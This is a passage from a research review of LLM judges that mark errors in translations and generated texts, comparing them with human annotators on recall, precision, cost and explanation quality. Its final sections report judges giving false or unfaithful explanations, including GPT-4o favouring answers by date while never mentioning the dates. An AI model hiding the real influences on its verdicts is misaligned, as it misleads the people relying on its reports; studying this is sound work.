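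The researchers also tried giving the judge both translations of a passage in one call. Three models then became better at ranking translations by accuracy and fluency, and Gemini 3 Flash put the better translation first in 73.3% of pairs instead of 68.0%. F1 did not improve, because the models raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer errors. Gemini 3 Flash's recall fell from 38.9% to 32.5%. But people without translation training found more errors when they saw both translations, and their recall rose from 31.8% to 39.3%.

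### Several calls for one text

A developer can call the model again to look for errors that one call missed. Popov and colleagues tried dividing the work between calls, having the model review its own report, and merging several reports. In the table, "merged" means that a model combined the reports into one. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5.4 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
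| Separate calls for meaning and form, lists joined | 54.8 | 37.6 | 44.6 |
| Separate calls for meaning and form, merged | 41.0 | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Review that can only add errors | 58.4 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Review that can add and edit errors | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Three runs of one model, merged | 57.0 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
| Three different models, merged | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Five different models, merged | 62.6 | 42.1 | 50.3 |

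#### Dividing the work

Using one call to find errors of meaning and another to find errors of form made the report worse. When the researchers joined the two lists of errors, many entries overlapped or contradicted each other. Having a model merge the lists instead removed false alarms but also real errors.

It might work better to also give each call different material. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* gives the accuracy call the source and the translation, but gives the fluency call only the translation, so that the model isn't distracted by questions of meaning. A third call reads the whole translated document to check that names and terms stay consistent. This third call changed 10.1% of the scores but did not change the ranking of translation systems. WMT had not yet released its human annotations, so it is not known whether the changes were improvements.

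#### Reviewing a report

Asking GPT-5.4 to add missing errors to its own report increased recall, but the model added so many doubtful cases that F1 fell. Letting it also edit the existing entries improved on a single call by only 0.4 points.

A program can do some checks without another call to a model. Guttmann and colleagues used one to delete entries that quoted words missing from the translation. If a model had listed the same error under several severities, the program kept only the most severe entry. On Czech–German translations, this removed 50% of the errors that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters reported, but only 7% of those from Gemini 3 Flash.

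The researchers also had each model write a corrected translation in the same answer as the error report. If a model suggested a correction but did not use it in its own corrected translation, the reported error might be a false alarm. Removing such errors from the report helped little, and the researchers concluded that this filtering needs a model that is very good at correcting translations.

#### Merging reports

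Merging the reports of three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the best F1. Popov and colleagues used Claude to choose which entries to combine and which severity to keep. A simple vote would not work, because the models may mark the same error with different spans and severities.

F1 depended more on which model did the merging than on whether to merge at all. It was 52.1% with Claude and 50.7% with Gemini, but only 48.0% with GPT-5.4, which is lower than GPT-5.4's F1 from a single call.

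Most of the gain did not require different models, although the researchers attribute it to the models' diversity. Merging three runs of one model, with some randomness in its answers, raised F1 from 48.7% to 50.8%. Using three different models added another 1.3 points, which could be chance, since three runs with the single linguist's demonstrations had ranged from 37.5% to 40.3%. Adding two weaker models increased recall again but produced too many false alarms.

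OpeNLGauge, a judge developed by Kartáč and colleagues, also merges the error lists from its five models, but its overall score is the average of their scores. On a test of whether summaries were faithful to their articles, this average had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with human scores, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the individual models. This is evidence for averaging scores but not for merging lists, because the overall score doesn't depend on the merged list.

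OpeNLGauge excludes a judge's list from the merger if that judge's score is at least two standard deviations and at least one point from the average. This rule almost never applies, because with five judges a score can be two standard deviations from the average only if the other four scores are identical.

### Comparison with experts, and costs

The merged ORBIT report agreed with the gold annotations better than the third linguist did, with an F1 of 52.1% compared with 45.5%. It also found 82.0% of the major errors, while the linguist found 65.3%. The linguist ranked the better translation first more often (75.3% of pairs compared with 69.3%).

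If the judge has a higher F1 than an expert, its report resembles one linguist's annotation more than another linguist's does, but the judge is not necessarily right more often. The comparison is between three combined reports and one person's work, and combining several linguists' annotations might help too. Popov and colleagues also compared their designs on the same 600 translations they used for the final comparison, which tends to make the winning design look slightly better than it is.

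The result also depends on the method used to match spans. The single judges fell behind the linguist when spans could earn partial credit. When GPT-5.4 matched errors by their descriptions, the merged report still led, but only by 56.4% to 53.1%.

On other languages, the merged report had a higher F1 than a second human annotator on both MQM datasets, with 39.7% against 35.7% for English–German and 49.9% against 42.9% for Chinese–English. But merging made little difference compared with the single-call judge. F1 rose by 0.5 points for English–German and fell by 0.1 for Chinese–English.

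The ESA results were weaker. For English–Italian, the merged report found 78.5% of the major errors, compared with 37.2% for the second annotator, but its overall precision was only 10.5%. Its F1 was 18.2%, below the second annotator's 22.6%. The plain prompt based on the ESA guidelines beat both versions of ORBIT on all three ESA datasets.

The main advantage over experts is cost. The table gives the cost of evaluating 10,000 translations, with F1 from the English–Russian test.

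| Evaluator | F1 (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Professional linguist | 45.5 | $48,920 |
| Annotator without translation training, seeing both translations | 42.8 | $6,500 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.4 | $20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | $60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | $85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | $345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | $385 |
| Three models, merged | 52.1 | $1,720 |

The human costs cover one annotation per translation and exclude recruitment and training. By these figures, a linguist costs 28 times as much as the merged report, compared with 20 times in the study's summary.

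Merging is expensive compared with a single call, though. The three initial reports cost $815 in total, and merging them cost another $905. GPT-4.1 costs about a twenty-ninth as much as the whole procedure, and its F1 is 3.6 points lower. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from a few carefully agreed demonstrations, which cost little to reuse and raised F1 by about 10 points on the English–Russian data.

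## How do judges compare with human annotators?

People often disagree about the errors in a text, so a judge's agreement with them is hard to interpret on its own. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, tested automatic translation metrics on texts about chemistry, a subject new to the metrics. The metrics agreed with people at 0.78 to 0.83, while people agreed with one another at 0.96. The researchers recommend always comparing a metric's agreement with the agreement between people on the same kind of text.

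People agree much less on error spans. WMT's 2023 data contain three independent rounds of MQM annotation for each translation. Almaghout and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.51 between rounds, even though they counted two spans as a match if they shared a single character. When the error category also had to match, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.18 for grammar.

Agreement between human annotators is a benchmark for judges, but not an upper limit. Annotators can have low agreement even when every error they mark is real, because they may miss different ones. Suppose a text has ten errors, and two annotators each find a random five of them without any false alarms. On average they share 2.5 errors, so their F1 is 0.5. A judge that found all ten would have a precision of 5/10 and a recall of 5/5 against either annotator, for an F1 of 0.67.

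In other cases the annotation is probably at fault. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found that two rounds of human scores agreed no better, or barely better, than chance. Scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed far more with one round than with the other, which suggests that one round had problems. A judge can help find such rounds, but comparing its scores with theirs is a poor way to evaluate it.

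### The Apple study

Almaghout and colleagues, who work at Apple, made the broadest comparison so far. They used three datasets:

- **WMT 2023:** MQM annotations of English–German and Chinese–English translations, in three rounds.
- **Web pages:** MQM annotations of passages from web pages in 70 language pairs. Professional annotators made two rounds, and no passage had the same annotator twice.
- **WMT 2025:** ESA annotations in 14 language pairs, in two rounds.

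Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models received adapted versions of the human annotators' guidelines, without demonstrations. The table gives F1, counting two spans as a match if they share at least one character. In the rows for major and minor errors, the severity also has to match, so a judge that finds a minor error but calls it major gets no credit.

| Data and errors | Between people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
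|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023, all | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| WMT 2023, major | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| WMT 2023, minor | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Web pages, all | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Web pages, major | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Web pages, minor | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| WMT 2025, all | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
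| WMT 2025, major | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| WMT 2025, minor | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

On the WMT 2023 data, three of the four models came close to people on major errors, but none had more than about half the human F1 on minor ones. The gap also varied by type of error. On mistranslations, the most common specific type, the models scored 0.32 to 0.37, while people scored 0.37 against each other. On punctuation, the models scored 0.02 to 0.06, compared with 0.28 for people. No model matched any human annotation of untranslated text.

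Judges' weakness on minor errors matters more as translations improve, because the best systems increasingly differ only in small flaws. It matters less to someone using a judge to catch misleading statements.

The models may have seen the WMT 2023 annotations in training, which would make them look better than they are. They can't have seen the web pages, which Apple has never released. Gemini came nearly as close to human agreement on those pages as it did on the WMT data. On major errors it scored higher than the human annotators, mainly because they agreed so little with each other.

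#### Agreement on scores

The researchers also used *Krippendorff's alpha* to compare the scores that resulted from the annotations. Its formula is the same as gamma's, but with disagreement in place of disorder.

For scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores for the same text. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data.

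Alpha is stricter than correlation. Suppose a person gives three forecasts penalties of 0, 5 and 10, and a judge gives them 10, 15 and 20. The correlation is perfect, but the judge is always 10 points too harsh. The observed disagreement is 10² = 100. The average squared difference across all pairs of the six scores is also 100, so alpha is 0.

Researchers often treat 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. Agreement between people fell below this for almost all language pairs, as did agreement between models and people. Almaghout and colleagues point out that the threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

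To compare a model with people, they replaced each human round in turn with the model's annotations and recalculated alpha. The table shows how often this made a statistically significant difference across the 70 language pairs.

| Alpha with the model, compared with people only | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 25 | 25 | 3 | 10 |
| No significant difference | 38 | 34 | 12 | 42 |
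| Lower | 7 | 11 | 55 | 18 |

By this measure, Gemini and GPT-OSS did better than people more often than they did worse, but most of their successes (20 for Gemini and 19 for GPT-OSS) were among the 32 pairs that don't include English, where people agreed least. The researchers suggest that these pairs lack resources. But all 32 combine major languages, such as German and French or Japanese and Korean, so a shortage of annotators trained for these combinations seems a likelier cause than a shortage of text.

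People did better than the models on the WMT 2025 data, split into 44 combinations of language pair and subject area. Gemini's alpha was significantly higher than the human alpha in 8 combinations and lower in 20, and the other models did worse. For Egyptian Arabic, alpha was above 0.90 between people but negative for the models, which gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic.

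The human figures for WMT 2025 may be too high, though, because some annotations may be repeats by the same person. Perrella and colleagues did not use these figures as a human baseline. The WMT 2023 comparison is biased in the model's favor, because the model replaces only one of three human rounds and its alpha therefore includes some agreement between people. Even so, the human alpha was significantly higher in every case except Gemini's on Chinese–English, where the two were level.

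### Where models draw level

Perrella and colleagues compared people and models on four sets of MQM annotations, each with three rounds by different annotators. They used one round as the gold annotation and scored the other two against it, as they did the models. The table gives F1 in percent, with partial credit and micro-averaging.

| Evaluator | English–German, 2022 | English–German, 2023 | English–Chinese, 2022 | Chinese–English, 2023 |
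|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human round 1 | 43.6 | 36.7 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Human round 2 | 41.3 | 38.2 | 30.0 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 32.4 | 26.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.4 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 39.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.1 | 27.9 | 24.6 | 35.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.9 | 24.9 | 20.1 | 34.0 |

Human annotators outscored the models on English–German by at least 10 points in 2022 and 4 in 2023. On the other two language pairs, the best model beat one round of human annotation and came close to the other.

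The models tied with the human annotators on English–Chinese mainly because the human scores were more than 11 points lower than on English–German in 2022, while Qwen's F1 was almost the same. On Chinese–English, by contrast, the models did agree better with the gold annotation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on that pair came from a precision of 49% and a recall of 34%, while the first human round had about 40% for both. Claude reported fewer unmatched errors but missed more of the gold errors.

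An earlier study by Proietti and colleagues compared scores instead of spans on the same annotations and found that automatic evaluators consistently equalled or beat people. Perrella and colleagues suspect that noise in score comparisons hides some of the difference between people and automatic evaluators.

### The WMT 2025 span task

The gap is much larger in the official WMT 2025 results. GemSpanEval led the main entries with an average F1 of 13.5%, while Lavie and colleagues report an average of 47.5% for a second human annotator.

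However, the published human average is too high. It is supposed to cover the 14 language pairs that had a second annotation, but the figures for those pairs average 40.0%. Counting the two pairs without a second annotation as 100% gives exactly the published number. GemSpanEval averaged 13.0% on the same 14 pairs.

The gap also varies widely between languages. The next table shows F1 (%) for the second annotator and for the best of the main entries and baselines.

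| Language pair | Second annotator | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 93.4 | 35.4 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.0 | 20.6 |
| English–Serbian | 60.0 | 22.5 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 57.4 | 8.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 38.2 | 28.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 36.9 | 9.0 |
| Czech–German | 35.0 | 15.1 |
| English–Russian | 26.4 | 11.5 |
| English–Czech | 18.2 | 10.6 |
| English–Chinese | 12.3 | 8.9 |
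| English–Japanese | 12.0 | 10.1 |

The first four pairs raise the human average the most, probably because annotators often marked whole segments. Like the Maasai translations, many translations into Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri were unusable because they were in the wrong dialect, script or language. Without these four pairs, the human average falls to 27.1% and GemSpanEval to 10.1%, while Tagged Span Annotation reaches 11.1%.

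People were therefore still well ahead on most languages, but much of their advantage in the headline figure comes from noticing that a translation is unusable. Lavie and colleagues tested this separately by measuring how well the second annotator and Claude 4 identified translations that had received fewer than 10 of the 100 ESA points. The second annotator's F1 was 98% for Arabic, 78% for Bhojpuri and 86% for Serbian, while Claude 4, prompted to give scores, reached 77%, 61% and 73%. Claude was slightly ahead on Icelandic (49% against 46%) and Russian (16% against 13%), where the wrong language was not the main problem.

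For Japanese and Chinese, the systems and the second annotator had similar F1 scores, but these were around 10%, which is too low to determine whether a system was good.

A trained evaluator may not report more errors where people do. *In the Blind* reports that one such evaluator, xCOMET, often disagreed with people about which WMT 2025 translations had many errors. In all seven language pairs studied, xCOMET tended to mark fewer minor errors where people marked more errors.

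WMT26, held in October 2026, repeated the span task with 21 language pairs, including English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Its findings do not appear to have been published yet.

### Forecasts, phones and football

Kasner and colleagues also compared judges with people on 1,200 computer-written forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked errors in six categories, such as "contradictory" and "misleading".

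In most cases, the best models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) agreed with the crowdworkers as well as two people agreed with each other. But the researchers checked individual annotations by hand and found that this was a low standard.

They first examined 216 annotations by six models, without knowing which model had made each one. Half came from the data-to-text task and half from a task described below, in which models had to find propaganda techniques. The researchers judged 49.5% of the annotations fully correct and another 9.2% partly correct. They then examined 108 annotations by the crowdworkers, all from the data-to-text task:

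| Verdict | Crowdworkers' annotations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Real error, wrong category | 17 |
| Not an error | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

Kasner and colleagues conclude that models and qualified crowdworkers make mistakes at a similar rate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because half of their annotations came from the propaganda task, which was hard for all of them. The researchers also chose the same number of model annotations from every category, so rare categories had more influence than they would in normal use. A user can't tell from these figures how many of a judge's reports will be right.

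The models often found a real problem but put it in the wrong category, such as calling a contradiction incoherent. They also marked harmless details, like rounded numbers, as misleading. Clearer guidelines might prevent both mistakes. More worryingly, the models sometimes misread the data, for example by claiming there were no wind speed measurements when there were.

The check also showed that comparing models with crowdworkers can be misleading. Among the model annotations that the researchers judged correct, the overlap with human annotations was only 51%, or 24% if the category had to match. Such a comparison would therefore have counted a large share of the models' correct annotations as false alarms.

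The models were cheaper and faster than crowdworkers, who cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and took 129 seconds per text. Claude cost $10.50 per 1,000 texts and took 9 seconds per text, while o3-mini cost $3.60 and took 22 seconds.

The propaganda task differed in using human-written news articles and expert annotators, who had marked 18 techniques, such as appeals to authority. Before they discussed their differences, the experts agreed with one another at a gamma of 0.31, about twice the best model's agreement with them (0.16). A propaganda technique is not an error, but the result suggests that models that match crowdworkers on one task will not necessarily match experts on another. The larger number of categories probably also made the task harder.

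### Summaries of hotel descriptions

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied one-sentence advertisements that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. They recruited 124 crowdworkers to mark statements that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. Two people annotated each of the 496 advertisements.

The workers' annotations were poor despite three pilot studies and bonus payments for careful work. Each worker's set included two obvious errors as attention checks. One was an advertisement that promised views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, while Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. Experts from the hotel search company trivago then reviewed 60 of the human annotations and found that 32 marked something that wasn't an error. Some workers seem to have marked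 facts only because they couldn't find them quickly in a long description.

The table gives F1 for overlapping spans, regardless of category. Each range covers the comparisons with the two groups of annotators.

| Comparison | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One human group with the other | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o with people | 0.19–0.26 | 0.27–0.29 |
| Gemma 3 with people | 0.16 | 0.20–0.23 |

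Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reached the level of agreement between people. This holds for the longer descriptions, but GPT-4o matched that level on the shorter ones. GPT-4o was still not a good judge, because it marked 298 errors in advertisements where the two human groups had marked 144 and 161, and it often gave nonsensical reasons. The few errors o3-mini reported were real, but it missed most of the others.

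One way to deal with such disagreement is to ask many people. For another set of 120 hotel advertisements, the researchers used 19 to 22 judgments of each advertisement and defined the correct answer as the share of people who saw an invented fact in it. This treats disagreement as information about how doubtful a statement is. It also makes each text much more expensive to annotate and produces a score for the text rather than a list of errors.

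### Chatbot answers

Research on chatbot answers has mostly compared LLM judges with people on simpler decisions. For *REPA* (2025), Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues collected two answers to each of about 1,000 Russian questions. People and eight LLM judges decided which answer was better overall and on each of ten error types. The judges matched people less well than judges usually do in English, although the human and automatic rankings of the chatbots partly agreed. The judges did not have to locate any errors, so the results cannot be compared with F1 for spans.

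An older benchmark, ReaLMistake, is still often cited for the claim that language models can't find errors in one another's answers. Kamoi, Das and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024). Experts checked answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2, and twelve models had to decide whether each answer contained an error. The best models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, found few of the faulty answers, and all twelve did much worse than people.

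That result describes models from early 2024. Low recall is no longer typical of the strongest judges, at least in translation. In the ORBIT study, GPT-5.4 found more of the gold errors than a professional linguist did. But translation errors differ from the reasoning and knowledge errors in ReaLMistake, so the ORBIT result doesn't show how well a current model would do on ReaLMistake.

### Why the verdicts differ

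Three of the studies used the same WMT 2023 annotations for English–German and Chinese–English but reached different conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues found that all four models were worse than people at locating errors. Perrella and colleagues found that people did better than the models on English–German but only as well as the best models on Chinese–English. In the ORBIT study, Popov and colleagues found that their judge did better than a second human annotator on both language pairs. The human annotations themselves can't explain the disagreement, but the studies used different samples of them, as well as different models, prompts and matching rules.

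The ORBIT study helps separate these causes because it tested many evaluators on the same 600 English–Russian translations. All figures are percentages, and any overlap counts as a match.

| Evaluator | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional linguist | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 |
| Untrained annotators, seeing both translations | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 |
| Untrained annotators, seeing one translation | 31.8 | 46.4 | 37.7 |
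| WMT annotators | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with the ORBIT prompt | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with the ESA guidelines | 27.0 | 54.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 |

#### The prompt and the model

GPT-5.4 scored 14 points below the linguist with the GEMBA-MQM prompt, but 3 points above with the ORBIT prompt, which includes two carefully chosen demonstrations. Testing only the first prompt would have led to the conclusion that the model was far below expert level. Almaghout et al. and Perrella et al. both used prompts without demonstrations, so their results may understate what the same models can do.

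Changing the model had a smaller effect in this case. Moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 raised F1 from 27.0% to 31.3% with the GEMBA-MQM prompt, and from 35.5% to 36.2% with the ESA guidelines. But these two models are closely related, and larger differences between models matter more. In the data-to-text experiment, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 0.23, compared with 0.18 for Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that doesn't reason before it answers. Almaghout and colleagues limited their models' reasoning, which probably made the error reports worse too. Stronger models than any in these studies have since come out.

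#### The annotators

Whether a judge does better or worse than human annotators depends on who the annotators are. GPT-5.4 with the ESA guidelines did much worse than the linguist and slightly worse than untrained annotators who saw one translation at a time, but far better than the WMT annotators. Studies that use crowdworkers or hurried annotators as the benchmark will therefore make the judge look better.

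Such annotations also leave out many errors, which is a problem when they are used as the gold standard. In their earlier study of the RATE protocol, Popov and colleagues found that RATE annotators marked 90% of the errors in WMT's ESA annotations, while the WMT annotators marked only 21% of the RATE errors. Two automatic evaluators, xCOMET and GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4o, covered 81% to 85% of the WMT errors but only 33% to 44% of the RATE errors.

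The WMT figures make the evaluators look thorough, and the RATE figures show that they missed most of what professional translators would mark.

#### The matching rule

Almaghout and colleagues calculated F1 for both overlapping spans and individual characters. On the WMT 2025 data, the best model scored 0.31 for spans and 0.18 for characters. Human annotators scored 0.45 and 0.43, so the gap was almost twice as large for characters.

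The ranking of the models also depended on the measure. On the WMT 2023 data, GPT-OSS scored slightly above Gemini for overlapping spans (0.44 against 0.43) but well below it for characters (0.31 against 0.39).

#### Where ORBIT fits

ORBIT's expert-level result is the most favourable for judges, but the conditions also favoured them. The models were among the strongest of their time, the demonstrations followed the same protocol as the gold annotation, and professional linguists had marked errors thoroughly. The scoring also counted any overlap as a match. With partial credit instead, the single-model judges scored below the linguist.

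A developer can copy most of these conditions, and a thorough gold annotation is a better test than a sparse one, so the conditions don't invalidate the result. But the result only shows what a well-designed judge can do in one language pair. It doesn't show how well a plain prompt would work in Bhojpuri or on a hotel advertisement.

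## Are the explanations correct, and do they show why the judge decided as it did?

Suppose a judge marks "dry" in the weather forecast and explains, "The data give snow for Tuesday." The word is an error, but the explanation is false because the data give rain. An editor who trusted the explanation would change "dry" to "snowy", which is also wrong.

A correct explanation can still mislead readers about why the judge gave a score. Suppose the judge scores a forecast 2 out of 5 and correctly explains, "The data give rain for Tuesday," but would have given it a 4 if the prompt had not mentioned that a cheap model wrote it. The explanation leaves out the effect of that mention on the score.

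*How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reflects how the system reached its result. Human reviewers can check an explanation against the data, but finding out whether it is faithful takes an experiment.

### Real errors with false explanations

Kartáč and colleagues checked spans and explanations separately for OpeNLGauge, in which five open models with 27 to 123 billion parameters write reports and a sixth, the supervisor, merges the reports. The supervisor also repairs faulty entries, such as one that quotes two separate passages. The researchers used this ensemble to write about 38,000 reports and trained a smaller judge, the *distilled* version with 8 billion parameters, to imitate those reports.

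Five experts reviewed the errors that three evaluators reported in computer-written basketball reports, using the same 40 inputs for each evaluator.

| | Ensemble | Distilled version | TIGERScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 366 | 308 | 65 |
| Span contains an error | 303 (83%) | 221 (72%) | 21 (32%) |
| Span contains no error | 47 | 56 | 2 |
| No span given | 14 | 21 | 42 |
| Invented span | 2 | 10 | 0 |
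| Explanation fully correct | 230 (63%) | 119 (39%) | 25 (38%) |

TIGERScore scored 32% largely because it usually failed to give a location. Of the 23 spans it did mark, 21 contained an error, and 17 of the 42 entries without a location had a correct explanation. The 32% therefore does not mean that it invented most of the errors it reported.

In the detailed counts, 72% of the ensemble's 303 correct spans had a fully correct explanation and 7% had an incorrect one. Most of the rest had explanations that were partly correct or incomplete. For the distilled version, only 49% of the correct spans had a fully correct explanation, and 19% had an incorrect one. The smaller model had evidently learned to locate errors better than to explain them.

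The study was small, in-house and limited to one kind of text. It also provides little evidence about missed errors. The ensemble marked fewer than 8 correct spans per text, while Thomson and Reiter's annotators had found about 20 errors in each basketball report.

Kasner and colleagues checked 216 model annotations by hand, including the explanations. They judged 50.5% of the explanations correct and 12.5% partly correct. Reasoning models did somewhat better, with 58.3% fully correct. Some of the bad explanations covered only one of several problems in a span. Others cited facts missing from the text as a problem or treated an opinion, such as "long-lasting usage", as a factual error.

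Occasionally, the explanation contradicted the annotation. One model marked a passage as an error and explained that it "aligns with the data, providing coherent information". Most of these cases came from GPT-4o, although the output format should have made it write the explanation before the span. A second check could easily catch such entries, since the explanation describes the passage as correct.

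A correct overall verdict doesn't guarantee a valid explanation either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted an error in one of two answers and had models choose the better answer and say why. On 245 difficult pairs, they looked only at the cases where a model had chosen correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a valid reason in 83.3% of these cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 44.4%. (Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the reasons.)

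### Invented errors

For DEE, the trained judge from the AntEval project, Zhang and colleagues had experts assess whole reports with two measures:

- *Error coverage* is the share of reports that include every gold error.
- The *veridicality rate* is the share of reports that include no errors beyond the gold ones.

If a report on the forecast lists "dry" and "thunderstorms" but not "is", it fails on coverage but passes on veridicality. DEE's full reports reached 83.2% coverage and 89.1% veridicality. When the experts assessed only DEE's first step, which names the broad error categories, the figures were 89.4% and 93.3%.

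That first step seems to reduce false alarms, since a version of DEE trained without it reached only 84.3% veridicality. Coverage was lowest for stories, perhaps because they contain more errors and a report fails if it misses even one. DEE missed the most errors in the reliability category, which includes invented facts.

Both measures are strict for texts with many errors but lenient for others, because an empty report always passes on veridicality. Zhang and colleagues describe human scores for the test texts but no human error lists, so the gold errors may come from GPT-4, whose reports DEE learned to imitate. Neither measure tests the explanations. A report that marks "dry" as an error and gives a made-up reason, such as snow, would pass as long as "dry" is a gold error.

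### Testing an error by repairing it

If a reported error is real, correcting it should improve the text. *MQM-APE* turns this idea into a filter for translation errors, with one model doing all the work:

1. The model lists the errors in a translation, using the GEMBA-MQM prompt.
2. For each error, it rewrites the translation to correct that error.
3. It compares each rewritten version with the original, twice, to reduce the influence of their order. If the new version isn't better, a program deletes the error from the list.

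In the forecast example, replacing "dry" with "rainy" would improve the text, so that error would stay in the report. If "warmer" had been mistakenly reported as an error, it would be removed, because changing it to "milder" would not improve the text.

With eight open models, the filter mainly removed minor errors. It raised the precision of the marked words for every model, but only by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For the larger Llama 3 model, precision rose from 16.2% to 17.2%, so most of the marked words still didn't match the human annotation. The filter also made the models' scores agree better with human scores. Deleting errors at random made them agree less, so the improvement didn't come just from shortening the lists.

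A false alarm can survive in several ways:

- **The comparison is lenient.** *MQM-APE* checked the models' choices against CometKiwi, a trained reference-free metric. The six general-purpose models recognised 84% to 99% of the improvements, but only 64% to 76% of the versions they preferred were better according to CometKiwi.
- **One rewrite can correct several errors.** If the model rewrites the whole second sentence of the forecast because of "warmer", it may also correct "is". The new version is better, so the false alarm stays.
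- **The model can repeat its own mistake.** If it misreads the data and thinks Wednesday will be colder, it will mark "warmer", change it to "colder" and prefer the result.

A different evaluator in the last step could help with the repeated mistakes. CometKiwi gave similar results overall in that step and took less computation. Without it, the rewriting and comparison generate over twice as many tokens as the original report.

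The filter can also delete real errors, for example when the model can't correct them. *MQM-APE* measures precision but not recall, so it is unknown how many real errors the filter deletes.

Repairing the text doesn't test the explanations, because the model receives only the span and category of each error. If it also had to follow the explanation, the judge that wrongly cited snow in its explanation would change "dry" to "snowy". The forecast would still be wrong, and the filter might delete a real error because its explanation was false.

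### Does the score follow from the report?

Terentowicz and colleagues tested the faithfulness of error reports in the OpeNLGauge format, where a score from 1 to 5 follows the list of errors. They edited the finished list and had the same model choose the score again, with the edited list in place of its own. If the score depends on the list, making the listed errors more serious should lower it.

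The table shows how often the score changed for news summaries, in percent.

| Edit to the error list | Gemma 2 27B | Nemotron 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity numbers raised by 2 | 68 | 28 | 51 |
| Explanations reworded to sound 2 grades worse | 60 | 44 | 33 |
| Both | 79 | 61 | 68 |
| Two errors removed | 30 | 41 | 37 |
| Critical error added | 71 | 66 | 50 |

The critical error covered the whole text, had the highest severity and came with the explanation that it completely ruined the text's quality. Even so, 29% to 50% of the scores stayed the same. For stories, 56% to 81% did.

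Removing errors sometimes lowered the score when it should have raised it, typically in 1% to 3% of cases but in up to 18% for some combinations of model and quality.

Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to the wording of an explanation than to the severity number. Their results support this mainly when the edits made errors milder. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, lowering severity by two grades changed more scores when done through the wording than through the number. But when the edits made errors more severe, changing the number had the larger effect in seven of the nine.

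An unchanged score doesn't prove that the original explanations were unfaithful. The model still has the text as input when it produces the new score, so removing "dry" from the list of errors doesn't remove the error from the forecast. When an invented critical error is added to the list, leaving the score unchanged may even be correct. And with only five possible scores, a small edit may have too little effect to change the score.

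The experiment shows that the list of errors often doesn't determine the score. When Nemotron assessed the factual accuracy of summaries, 74% of the summaries it scored 4 did not reach 5 even after the researchers lowered the severity of every error by two. A user therefore can't assume that a text lost its last point because of the errors listed.

Calculating the score from the severities, as TIGERScore does, solves this problem, but Terentowicz and colleagues note that the resulting scores agree less with human scores. The calculation also can't show why the judge listed an error. No published study appears to have tested directly whether a judge's explanation gives its actual reason for marking an error, for example by checking whether "The data give rain for Tuesday" led a judge to mark "dry".

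### Explanations that leave out an influence

The closest evidence comes from judges that choose between two texts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of two answers to a question was better and why. They added a note that one answer was from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the dates. GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950, but never mentioned the dates in its explanations.

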